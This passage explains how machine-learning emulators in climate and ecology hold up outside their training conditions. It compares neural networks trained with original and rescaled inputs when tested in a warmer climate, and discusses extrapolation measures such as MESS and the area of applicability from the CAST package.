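The main test used simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean. The researchers trained models in a climate 4 K colder than the reference climate and tested them in one 4 K warmer, a gap of 8 K. They also tested the models on a cold planet with continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

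| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Cold ocean planet, held-out data | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

On held-out data from the cold climate, the two networks had almost the same error. In the warm climate, the network with the original inputs had five times the error of the network with rescaled inputs, and nearly three times the error of a plain linear regression. Its performance in the warm climate also got worse as it trained longer on the cold one, while the network with rescaled inputs mostly kept improving. The researchers had chosen the rescalings by testing them in the reference climate, so the warm climate was a new test.

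Replacing specific humidity with relative humidity produced most of the improvement, reducing the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten. The networks' inputs included no greenhouse gases other than water vapour, so the networks could not respond to a change in carbon dioxide.

The rescaling was designed for warming and was less reliable for other changes. On the planet with continents, it helped the network a great deal, but linear regression with the original inputs did even better. When the researchers reversed the test, training the network on the cold planet with continents and testing it on the cold ocean planet, its error was 312 with rescaled inputs and 247 with the original inputs.

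All these tests were offline, so the network received correct inputs at every step. In an online test, the network runs inside a climate model and its errors affect its later inputs. *Navigating the Noise* (2023) suggests that rescaled inputs might help online even in an unchanged climate, because the feedback between network and model can push the simulated atmosphere outside the training distribution.

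*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) tested relative humidity as an input online, in a running model of a climate 4 K warmer. Two versions of a convection network, both trained only on the current climate, performed equally well offline in that climate. In the warmer climate, the version with relative humidity had a root-mean-square error of 3.72 W/m² in the heat radiated to space, compared with 4.98 for the other, and it also tended to simulate precipitation better. The benefit of relative humidity therefore carries over to online use. But some errors were larger with relative humidity, possibly because the clouds held too much liquid water. Performance also still deteriorated with warming, which the paper attributes to other inputs whose ranges had shifted.

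Rescaling can also hide a change that matters, as the anomaly version of quantile mapping did in Colorado. Rescaled inputs help only if the same rescaled values still lead to the same outcome, and knowing whether they do requires understanding the physics.

### Many variables and the choice of distance

With enough variables, almost any new point falls outside the training range of at least one. Suppose each variable has a 1 per cent chance of being outside its range, independently of the others. With two variables, 2 per cent of points have a negative MESS value. With 158, the number of temperatures and humidities in Sanford's columns, 80 per cent do. The share is smaller for real variables because they are correlated. The range check on 79 temperatures flagged only 0.6 per cent of columns, partly because temperatures at neighbouring heights rise and fall together.

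Distance is a poor way to separate familiar points from novel ones when there are many variables. For independent, normally distributed variables, the distance between two random points typically varies by about half its average when there are two variables, but by only 7 per cent when there are 100. The nearest training point is then not much closer than an average one.

Weighting the variables by importance reduces this problem, although Meyer and Pebesma concede that the weighting lacks a formal statistical justification. The weights also come from a model fitted to the past. In the five-place example, temperature and rainfall changed together, so the model could have used temperature alone, giving rainfall a weight of zero. The hot, wet place would then have a dissimilarity index of 0, because one training place has exactly its temperature. If rainfall does matter, the prediction could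 be badly wrong even though the index is 0.

Replacing rainfall with its logarithm also changes the distances but leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged, so the same prediction can move in or out of the area of applicability. The index measures distance only to the nearest training point, which may be isolated. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore describes an additional measure, the number of training points within the threshold distance.

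The area of applicability depends on the type of cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random splits gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, while holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a much larger area. The true errors within those areas were close to the estimates, at 0.024 and 0.043 respectively. A map of the area is therefore meaningful only with its error estimate.

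No measure of the inputs can detect a change in how they relate to the outcome. The ocean emulator tested on the mid-Holocene responded too weakly even though almost all its temperatures and salinities were within their training range. If an omitted factor causes the change, adding it to the inputs may not make the measure more useful. For example, if a model of plant growth includes carbon dioxide and the concentration keeps rising, every day in 2090 will have a negative MESS value, so the map will no longer distinguish days when the model will fail from days when it will work.
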